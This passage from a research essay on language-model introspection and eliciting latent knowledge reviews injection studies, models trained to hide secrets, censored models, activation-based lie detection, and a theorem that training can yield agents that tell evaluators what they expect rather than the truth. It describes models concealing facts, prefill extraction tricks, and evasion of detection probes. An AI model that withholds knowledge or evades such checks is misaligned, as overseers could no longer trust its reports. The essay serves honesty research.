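These results are strong evidence against the claim that the open models detect injections as such. They are weaker evidence against introspection, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, because a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. Someone can know she has a tune in her head without knowing whether she heard it on the radio or remembered it. A model with only two answers to choose from might also reasonably use "injection" for any thought someone else had planted.

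Claude may also differ from the open models. Lindsey injected a concept into Claude models while they read an unrelated sentence, and asked them either what they were thinking about or what the sentence was. All of the models did well above chance at both naming the concept and copying the sentence, so they weren't simply mistaking the injected concept for text. But this task is easier than telling an injected concept from a thought that the text itself caused.

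### Noticing a thought without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports that large open models could detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably name the concept the researchers had injected. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came earlier than right ones. The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept.

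The vault program is in a similar position when its reporting routine can read K but not D. If a model's report works this way, it may involve a very thin meta-representation, such as "there is something odd here". Lederman and Mahowald argue that such a mechanism is consistent with leading theories of introspection in philosophy and psychology.

Thinness also makes the sceptical reading more plausible, because a simple alarm could do the same job. Internality is also in doubt because correct guesses come late. By the time a model names the concept, the injection may have influenced several of the words it has written, and the model could be picking up hints from them. Lindsey's rule that the model must report detecting an injection before it names the concept protects the claim of detection from this problem better than it protects the identification of the concept.

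### From the injection to the report

A single direction that makes a model more likely to say "yes" can't explain every case in which the model detects an injected concept. If *d* is that direction, adding α*v* to the model's activations pushes them along *d* by α(*v*·*d*), and adding −α*v* pushes them equally far the other way, so at most one of the two could trigger a detection. Uzay Macar and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They took pairs of concepts that the model often detected, and injected the difference between the two vectors in both directions. In 23.3% of pairs, the model reported a thought both times.

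They then traced the steps from injection to report:

1. Without an injection, features in the later layers promote the answer "no". Macar and colleagues call these *gates*.
2. An injection activates many features in the layers just after it, some specific to the concept and others more general. These *evidence carriers* each respond to a disturbance in a particular direction.
3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which lets the model say "yes".

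When the researchers left the injection in place but returned the gates to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, it still named the concept 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%. Detecting a thought and identifying it therefore rely on largely separate mechanisms. The circuit resembles one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names switch off a default refusal to answer.

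Post-training matters here too. Before it, Gemma reported a thought about 40% of the time, whether or not researchers had injected one. OLMo, an open model released at several stages of training, still could not detect injected thoughts after its developers trained it to imitate good responses. It began to do so only when they trained it on pairs of better and worse responses.

The usual tests may underestimate what models can detect. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% at a lower injection strength, though false alarms also rose from zero to 7.3%. Training a small vector and adding it permanently to the model raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. The researchers suspect this vector mainly makes the model's reports more assertive and doesn't change how it detects concepts.

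In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed a model ten labeled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which word they had altered, rather than asking a yes-or-no question. They read the answer from the first token, so the model couldn't base it on text it had already written.

| Model | Chose the right word after an injection | Answered "none" without an injection |
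|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads that influence the answers. *Gate heads* in the middle layers influence whether the model reports an injection, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer influence which word it names. In one experiment, the researchers set the gate heads' outputs to those produced by an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs to those produced by an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word on 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' word on 3–5%. Returning the gate heads to their normal outputs made the models more likely to answer "none", even when the router heads still carried the injection's location.

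Zou and colleagues think this supports a form of metacognition, because the model processes information about its state and controls whether to report it. But a fire alarm panel also has one circuit that controls whether the alarm rings and another that shows which room set it off. Having two stages rules out a direct translation from the injection into an answer, but a sceptic can accept that and still doubt that the model has a meta-representation.

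They also argue that the models are not using a generic anomaly detector. When they injected random directions of the same size as the concepts, the models reported an injection no more often than when nothing was injected. This result isn't decisive, because Zou and colleagues had searched a large vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the models located best and made no such selection among the random directions. An anomaly detector could also be sensitive to only some directions. In Lindsey's study, random vectors did trigger some reports from Opus 4.1 (9 in 100 trials), but only when they were much larger than the concept vectors that worked best.

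### Information that never reaches the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no introspection in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights. He gave each model an ordinary test question, altered its activations, and asked it whether its computation had changed. He then compared the answers with those from sham runs, in which he altered nothing. A model that always said "yes" would get no credit, because it would give the same answer in both kinds of run.

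Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Ferrara could rule out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points. He also checked that his method could detect the ability if a model had it, by training a model to report such changes. That model correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, with changes in directions not used in training.

Linear probes detected from the activations whether Ferrara had intervened, with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0% in the two models he studied most closely. By the last layer before the answer, the probes made no errors on new cases. Ferrara concludes that the information is present in the activations and that the failure occurs between the internal state and the report.

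The probes can succeed even if the model never uses the trace that an intervention leaves in the residual stream. Ferrara has shown that an outside observer can decode the intervention, but not that the model computes that one occurred. Training a model to report interventions may therefore add a mechanism for detecting them that the model didn't have before.

One of his results suggests that Qwen2.5-7B does use some of the information. The model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but was less confident in that answer after a real intervention (AUROC 0.647). It might be monitoring itself, but the intervention could also have lowered its confidence directly, without any self-monitoring.

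Ferrara's models are about the same size as those of Zou and colleagues, so size alone can't explain why Ferrara found nothing while Zou and colleagues found a clear effect. The strength of the interventions may matter more. Zou and colleagues added vectors three to six times as large as the activations they altered, and chose the layer, strength and concepts that worked best. Together, the studies show that small models can report some extreme changes under favourable conditions, but that this ability doesn't extend to a broader range of changes. Neither study tested models as capable as Opus 4.1, let alone newer ones.

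### Decisions and descriptions with a shared source

All the injection experiments put models in a situation that they would never meet in ordinary use. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied states that a model acquires by training. They taught open models to choose products for 100 fictional characters. A character's preferences consist of five hidden weights, *p*₁ to *p*₅, and the value of a product *x* to that character is

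*U*(*x*) = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅

where *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the product's features, such as the noise and price of a washing machine, each measured from the bottom of its range and divided by the width of that range. The model saw only pairs of products and the right choices. Because the weights were random, it couldn't work them out from common sense.

The researchers then estimated the weights that the model's choices followed, and asked the model in a separate conversation to state the weights in numbers. They measured how closely the stated weights matched the ones in its choices, with 1 for a perfect correlation. In a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, good choices came long before good descriptions:

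| Point in training | Choices match the hidden weights | Descriptions match the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model resembles the lock-only vault program, because it uses the preferences to choose but mostly can't report them. By step 3,000 it can do both, although nobody trained it to describe the weights. The researchers found that what it had learned about the preferences had moved 5 or 6 layers earlier. In a smaller model that couldn't describe its preferences, they got much better descriptions by training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Perhaps the parts of the network that put things into words can use the information only if it is available early enough.

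They also built 32 pairs of models in which both models chose equally well but only one could describe its preferences accurately. For each model, they scored how much each part of its recent training contributed to its choices and to its descriptions. The average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. Descriptions relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the others.

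This is a promising way to check a report without already knowing the right answer, since someone could compare the scores without reading the report. It also bears on what Lindsey calls grounding, because a shared source makes it less likely that the model invented its description separately. But it doesn't show that the model represents its own state. When asked what a fictional character such as Gregor Samsa would want in a washing machine, the model could answer by consulting what it has learned about Gregor. In the vault program, this would correspond to connecting D to both the lock and the reporting routine without adding K. As in the transparency account, the model can answer what sounds like a question about itself by considering the question's subject matter.

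### An experiment that would separate the two readings

On the sceptical reading, an injection disturbs the model's processing and the disturbance triggers the words "I detect a thought". On the other reading, the model also represents that it is in a certain state and bases its report on that representation. Both readings predict most of the results so far, so higher detection rates wouldn't show which is correct.

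Singh and colleagues suggest looking for an internal signal with three properties. First, it should respond to various kinds of abnormal processing, if that is what it represents. Second, other processes should use it as information about the model, for example to adjust how cautiously the model answers. Third, researchers should be able to separate the signal from whatever usually triggers it. If it seems to track the size of the activations, they could test large activations without an injection, and injections that leave the size unchanged.

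An experiment could combine these ideas by imitating the power cut that resets K and leaves D alone:

1. Give a model two unrelated questions in one prompt, and inject a misleading concept into its activations for the first.
2. Find the signals that control whether it reports an injection and which question it names.
3. Leave the injected concept in place, but replace those signals with ones from a run where the injection was in the second question.
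4. Let the model answer both questions, then allow it to recheck one of them, without mentioning injections.

If the model represents its own states, it should now recheck its second answer and name the second question in its report, even though the injected concept distorted the first answer. The signals would then be a record of where its processing went wrong, and like K, that record could be false while the state it describes stayed the same. If the report changed but the model still rechecked its first answer, the signals would only trigger a particular kind of sentence. The experiment by Zou and colleagues with gate and router heads comes close to the third step, but they measured only what the models reported.

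## Does the distinction sharpen the notion of knowledge in eliciting latent knowledge?

Developers who want to know whether the diamond is gone need an answer they can trust, whether or not the system represents its own states. The distinction between computed, accessible and self-attributed facts is useful to them only if it changes what they should do when an answer is missing or wrong.

### Four programs after a theft

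Suppose a thief takes the diamond at night while the camera shows old footage. The owner has noticed nothing, and she questions the vault program. What she learns depends on which version she has. It may be the lock-only version, the shared version or one of these two:

- The *filtered* version has K and all the connections. The thief has bribed a programmer to add a filter that replaces every answer about the diamond or the readings with "no data" whenever K is 1.
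- The *cut-cable* version also has K, but the thief cut the scale's cable before lifting the diamond. D is blank, and a bug has left K at 1.

The table shows whether each program knows about the theft under each of the three views. Knowledge requires a computed fact under "computing", an accessible fact under "access", and a self-attributed fact under "self-representation".

| Version | Views on which it knows | Reply to "Is the diamond there?" | Reply to "Do you have a reading?" | What a technician finds in its memory |
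|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-only: computed, not accessible | computing | "no data" | "no data" | D is 0, and changing it affects only the lock |
| Shared: accessible, not self-attributed | computing, access | "no" | "yes", after fetching D to check | D is 0, and changing it also affects replies and patrols |
| Filtered: self-attributed and withheld | computing, access, self-representation | "no data" | "no data" | D is 0, K is 1, and a filter blocks the replies |
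| Cut-cable: self-attributed, never computed | none | "no data" | "yes" | D is blank and K is 1 |

The cut-cable program's false record is not knowledge of the theft under any view, because even the most demanding view requires the program to hold the fact as well as the record.

The lock-only and filtered programs give the same replies to both questions, and reading D doesn't distinguish them either, because D is 0 in both. To tell them apart, the technician has to change D and see which routines respond, or find the filter. The owner can still do so by checking whether the planner sends guards to the exits.

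With a language model, the technician would read activations instead of registers. Some models have been in roughly the position of the cut-cable program. For example, a familiar author's name seems to have led Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper it couldn't recall. A convincing match for the lock-only program is harder to find. Claude can wrap lines without the line length appearing in its J-space, but it can state the length when asked.

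### A system that cannot report and one that will not

The lock-only and filtered programs need different repairs. Rewarding honesty or asking clever questions won't help with the lock-only program, because its reporting routine has no source of information about the diamond. Someone has to connect D to that routine or read D directly. The filtered program already has this connection, so the owner needs to remove the filter or find a question it doesn't catch. The cut-cable program has nothing to elicit, so she should send a guard to check on the diamond.

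If the owner mistakes the cut-cable program for the filtered one, she may keep questioning it about a reading it doesn't have. A language model under that pressure might eventually make up an answer, and she might believe she had extracted the truth.

Different kinds of honest statements also require different levels of self-knowledge. A system can honestly say that the diamond is gone only if it has access to that fact. It can honestly say "I don't know" only if it can check whether it has an answer, and the lock-only program's "no data" doesn't come from such a check. Honestly promising "I have told you everything I know about the diamond" requires much more, because the part of the system that makes the promise would need a reliable record of what all the other parts hold.

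### Models trained to deny what they use

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built models that resemble the filtered program. They trained three kinds of model to use a fact and to refuse to reveal it:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word.
- One follows an instruction that appears in its prompt in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, but won't say what the instruction is.
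- One answers as if the user were a woman (or, in another copy, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender.

The training text never contained the secret word or stated the user's gender outright, so the models had to infer them. To check this, the researchers gave the models tasks that required the secret. For example, the model with the gender secret answered 400 two-option questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. All three kinds of model did much better than before training, and about as well as an untrained model that had the secret in its prompt.

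A smaller language model then acted as an auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for and tried to guess the secret from a single exchange in which someone had pressed the audited model to reveal it. In some versions of the test, the auditor also received information from the audited model's activations or a second reply that the researchers had tricked that model into giving.

| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
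|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the reply only | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Also the words that a middle layer's activations favoured as the next token | 4% | 21% | 66% |
| Also the words whose encodings were most similar to the activations | 3% | 52% | 58% |
| Also descriptions of active sparse-autoencoder features | 1% | 26% | 87% |
| Also a reply that the researchers began with words such as "My secret is:" | 4% | 96% | 95% |
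| Also a message that the model wrote in the user's place | 7% | 97% | 98% |

The figures for the encoded instruction measure how closely the best of five guesses matched it. For gender, random guessing would be right half the time.

The simplest methods worked best. When the researchers wrote the first words of the reply, the model usually completed the sentence with its secret. They didn't change the model's weights, so they can't have added a missing connection. The models must already have been able to state the user's gender and the encoded instruction, so they were withholding this information rather than lacking access to it.

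The secret word was much harder to extract. Cywiński and colleagues think training had strongly suppressed the English word itself, and the tricks worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language.

The results for the secret word also show that a language model can refuse a question without activating the fact it is withholding. The vault program is misleading here, because D stays at 0 in the filtered program whatever the owner asks. When the model was giving hints, the auditor guessed the word 42% of the time from the hints alone, and about 85% of the time when also given a list of words from the activations. When someone demanded the word directly, the same kinds of list raised the success rate from 1% to at most 4%. Someone who wants to find a withheld fact in a model's activations should therefore read them while the model is doing something that requires the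 fact, not while it is denying it.

These experiments test whether a model can use a fact that it denies knowing, but they don't establish that the model knows it holds the fact. Cywiński and colleagues say that their models are aware of the secrets they keep, but the supporting tests measure only whether the models use those secrets. A model might deny knowing the user's gender because it was trained to answer that question that way, without representing the answer as false.

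One control would be a model trained to give the same denial but given no secret. If internal signals of having an answer, like those for familiar names, were stronger in the model with the secret while both models denied having one, that would be some evidence of a record.

### Censored models and unrelated honesty training

Models that researchers train to keep secrets may be easier to catch than models that withhold facts for other reasons. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3 models from Alibaba that often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false claims about them. The researchers asked 90 questions about these subjects and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model and checked with another.

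The smaller Qwen3 model conveyed 26% of the facts over ten answers to each question. After further training to be honest about unrelated matters, it conveyed 73%. The material for this further training contained none of these facts, so the model must have held them already.

It is less clear whether the training removed a filter or gave the model access it had lacked. Most of the evidence suggests that it removed a filter. The original models sometimes answered correctly, and they became more truthful when the researchers put 16 correct answers to other questions in the prompt. Even putting answers to ordinary chat questions in the prompt had a noticeable effect, perhaps because a prompt full of earlier conversation makes the model less likely to refuse. No method removed all the false answers.

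Casademunt and colleagues also asked the models to judge their own answers. When they presented an answer as another model's work, the censored models detected falsehoods almost as well as the uncensored model did. But when they asked directly whether the model's last answer had been inaccurate or biased, the smaller model said yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. It evidently had access to facts that showed the answers to be false, yet it couldn't or wouldn't use them reliably when asked about its own answers. A developer who relied on the direct question would have missed falsehoods that the same model detected when the answers were presented as another model's.

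In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) describe models that are closer to the filtered program. These models state the right answer in their hidden reasoning but leave it out of their reply, and they keep withholding it under questioning that gets earlier models to reveal it.

### Reading the answer that a model recognises

Developers could look for the answer in the model's activations instead of its replies. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests this on Cywiński's secret-keeping models, using a second language model to describe the activations in words. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and looks for a stronger response to the true one.

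Dingeto gives a model a multiple-choice question and records the activation *x* at the end of each option. On questions that the model is known to answer correctly, he calculates

*w* = average of (*x* for the right option − mean *x* for the wrong options)

For a new question, he scores each option as *x*·*w* and takes the highest-scoring option to be the one the model recognises. To detect concealment, he subtracts the score of the option the model chose from the highest score. If the scores are 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4 and the model chooses the option with 0.3, the gap is 1.7, which suggests that the model is hiding an answer. If all the scores are close to 0, the gap is small, which suggests that it has no answer to hide.

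Eight models were told to answer contrary to what they knew. The method identified the hidden answer with 70–87% accuracy, compared with 28–40% on questions the models didn't know and 25% for guessing. After *unlearning*, a kind of training meant to remove particular knowledge, accuracy on the targeted subject fell to about the level for unknown questions. The models also seem to make some use of what the method reads. Adding *w* to the activations at a wrong option made Google's Gemma 2 9B choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions.

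Dingeto says the method separates a model that will not answer from one that cannot, but the models that could not answer in his tests had lost the knowledge or never had it. A lock-only system, which can't report a fact that it acts on, might score as high as a system that is hiding the fact. If so, the method would distinguish the filtered program from the cut-cable one, but not from the lock-only one. The method also involves showing the model the right answer, so it detects whether the model recognizes that answer. A model trained to evade the method can defeat it.

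### Honesty in a causal diagram

All of these methods come into play after training. ELK asks for a training strategy that produces an honest system in the first place, and Friedl and colleagues prove that a large class of strategies can't guarantee one. They describe the problem with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. Its variables represent facts about the world, an agent's decisions, and the reward. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. A simple diagram of the SmartVault has these arrows:

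- from the diamond's presence to the scale reading and the camera footage;
- from the scale reading, the footage and the question to the AI's answer;
- from the footage to the evaluator's verdict;
- from the answer and the verdict to the reward.

A variable is *observable* at a decision if an arrow runs directly from it to that decision, and *latent* otherwise. The scale reading is observable to the AI but latent to the evaluator, while the diamond's presence is latent to both. No arrow runs from the diamond to the reward, because the developers can't base their feedback directly on something they don't observe.

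Friedl and colleagues represent the agent's beliefs by a second diagram, with probabilities, that describes how the agent takes the world to be. Suppose the agent observes *o* and someone asks it about a variable *Y*. The answer *y* is *honest* if, for every possible value *y*′,

P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*)

where P is the probability in the agent's own model. If the agent thinks there is a 45% chance that the diamond is under the floor, a 35% chance that someone has carried it off and a 20% chance that it is on the pedestal, its honest answer to "Where is the diamond?" is "under the floor". An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. With a lead copy on the pedestal, an agent that trusts the scale will give the honest answer "on the pedestal", which isn't truthful.

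A sufficiently capable agent's honest answer about a variable *Y* is also true if its observations determine *Y*. Let δ be the most reward that the agent loses in any situation by not acting optimally. Under certain conditions, the error in its probabilities is at most *C*δ for some constant *C*. An accurate model would give the true value of *Y* a probability of 1, so the agent gives it at least 1 − *C*δ. If *C*δ is below one half, the agent considers the true value the most probable one, so its honest answer is true.

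This makes it tempting to reward true answers in training and expect honesty to follow.

### Why perfect feedback doesn't guarantee honesty

An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that says what its evaluator would conclude. It is a more general version of the human simulator. The theorem shows that training may produce one even if the evaluator never makes a mistake during training. The proof goes as follows:

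1. Suppose the evaluator is right in every training situation but would be wrong in some situation outside training. In the SmartVault, the footage is accurate on every training night, but one day a thief will replace it.
2. Consider two goals. One is to give the answer that is most probable given everything the agent observes. The other is to give the answer that the evaluator would give.
3. On the training nights both goals call for the same answers, so any behaviour that is best for one is best for the other.
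4. On the night of the theft they call for different answers. The scale reading shows that the diamond is gone, and the evaluator, who sees only the footage, thinks it is there.
5. Now take an agent with an accurate model of the world that skilfully pursues the second goal. By step 3, it behaves perfectly in training.
6. If the training strategy may produce any agent that behaves perfectly in training, it may produce this one. On the night of the theft, this agent believes that the diamond is gone and says that it is there.

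A thousand more training nights with accurate footage would not help, because both kinds of agent would get full marks on all of them. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then under further assumptions *every* agent that maximises its reward will be dishonest.

Economists have ways to get people to reveal their private beliefs. In some sealed-bid auctions, for example, a buyer does best by bidding what the object is worth to him. Friedl and colleagues explain that such methods don't solve ELK. The auction works because the winner gets the object, but an AI system should stay honest after training, when nobody rewards it for its answers.

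### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the strategy is *indifferent*, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. Real training methods could favour some of these agents over others. For example, if an honest reporter were simpler than an evaluation simulator, training might usually produce the honest one. The theorem shows that developers can't be certain of avoiding a dishonest agent unless they know more about which agents their training method favours, but it doesn't show how likely a dishonest agent is.

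Strategies that use more than behaviour might supply that knowledge. If developers could tell from the activations how the scale influenced the answer, they could reject a reporter that ignored the scale. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on using such methods to provide feedback.

Other assumptions make the problem easier than it really is. The agent and the developers use the same variables, the agent is never wrong about what it observes, and every question asks for the value of a single variable. Christiano and colleagues worried about a predictor that has no variable for the diamond. The theorem shows that honesty is not guaranteed even without this difficulty, but it doesn't define an honest answer to a question that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

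### Which level of belief the theorem uses

The beliefs in the theorem are mostly at the level of computing a fact. Friedl and colleagues ascribe a model of the world to an agent because it behaves capably in many situations, and they allow it to represent the world "either implicitly or explicitly". The agent need not have any record of its beliefs. "I don't know" isn't a possible answer, since even an agent with little evidence has a most probable value to report.

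The definition of honesty, however, depends on access, because an honest answer is the best guess given what the agent observes *when it answers*. This makes little difference when there is a single decision, as in most of the discussion by Friedl and colleagues, but their diagrams allow several. We can draw the lock-only program with one decision for the lock, another for the answer, and an arrow from the scale only to the lock. The program then observes only the question when it answers. Because thefts are rare, its best guess is that the diamond is there, and the definition counts that answer as honest even while the lock is bolting the doors because the diamond is gone.

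This is a good reason to distinguish the levels. Friedl and colleagues say that honesty is always attainable, even for agents with limited knowledge, and their definition makes this plausible because an honest answer needs only the information that reaches whatever produces it. But a training strategy could then produce an honest program and still leave the owner ignorant of a fact the program acts on. A solution to ELK has to ensure both that the answer is honest and that the relevant facts reach whatever produces it.

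### Problems that the levels do not solve

In the diagram of the SmartVault, the AI observes the scale reading when it answers, so it has full access to the fact that a theft occurred. The theorem still applies. Finding out that a fact is accessible to the AI doesn't tell developers whether they have trained an honest reporter or an evaluation simulator, which is the central difficulty in ELK.

A sharper definition of knowledge wouldn't fix the existing proposals either, if Christiano and colleagues are right that these proposals fail even when there is little doubt about what the model knows.

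The target of ELK should remain what the system computes, without being narrowed to the higher levels. If ELK covered only self-attributed facts, a reporter could pass without reporting tampering that the predictor had computed and used, as long as the predictor kept no record of it. Restricting ELK to accessible facts would similarly exclude the lock-only program. The levels are more useful for working out why a particular answer failed.

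The experiments on secret-keeping models have limited relevance for a similar reason. The predictor in the original SmartVault problem isn't concealing anything. It predicts video, which may never have required it to put its calculations into words. Beginning a reply with "My secret is:" works on a model that can already describe its secret, but it might elicit nothing useful from a predictor whose knowledge of the tampering has no connection to language.

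Human simulators remain a problem when the questions are about self-knowledge. If developers add a question such as "Do you have any evidence of tampering that we can't see?", a human simulator can answer with what a person would conclude about the predictor from the footage. There is no tampering on the training nights, so the simulator and an honest reporter both answer "no". On the night of the theft, the simulator still answers "no". The theorem also applies to these questions if we treat "the predictor has evidence of tampering" as another variable that is latent for the evaluator.

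A defender of the distinction could reply that claims about a system's own states are easier to check than claims about the diamond. Developers could plant evidence of tampering in the predictor's activations and see whether the reporter's answer changed, without knowing what had happened in the vault. This test would catch a reporter that looked only at the footage. But the developers would first have to find out how the predictor represents tampering, and if they could do that reliably, they could look for the evidence themselves.
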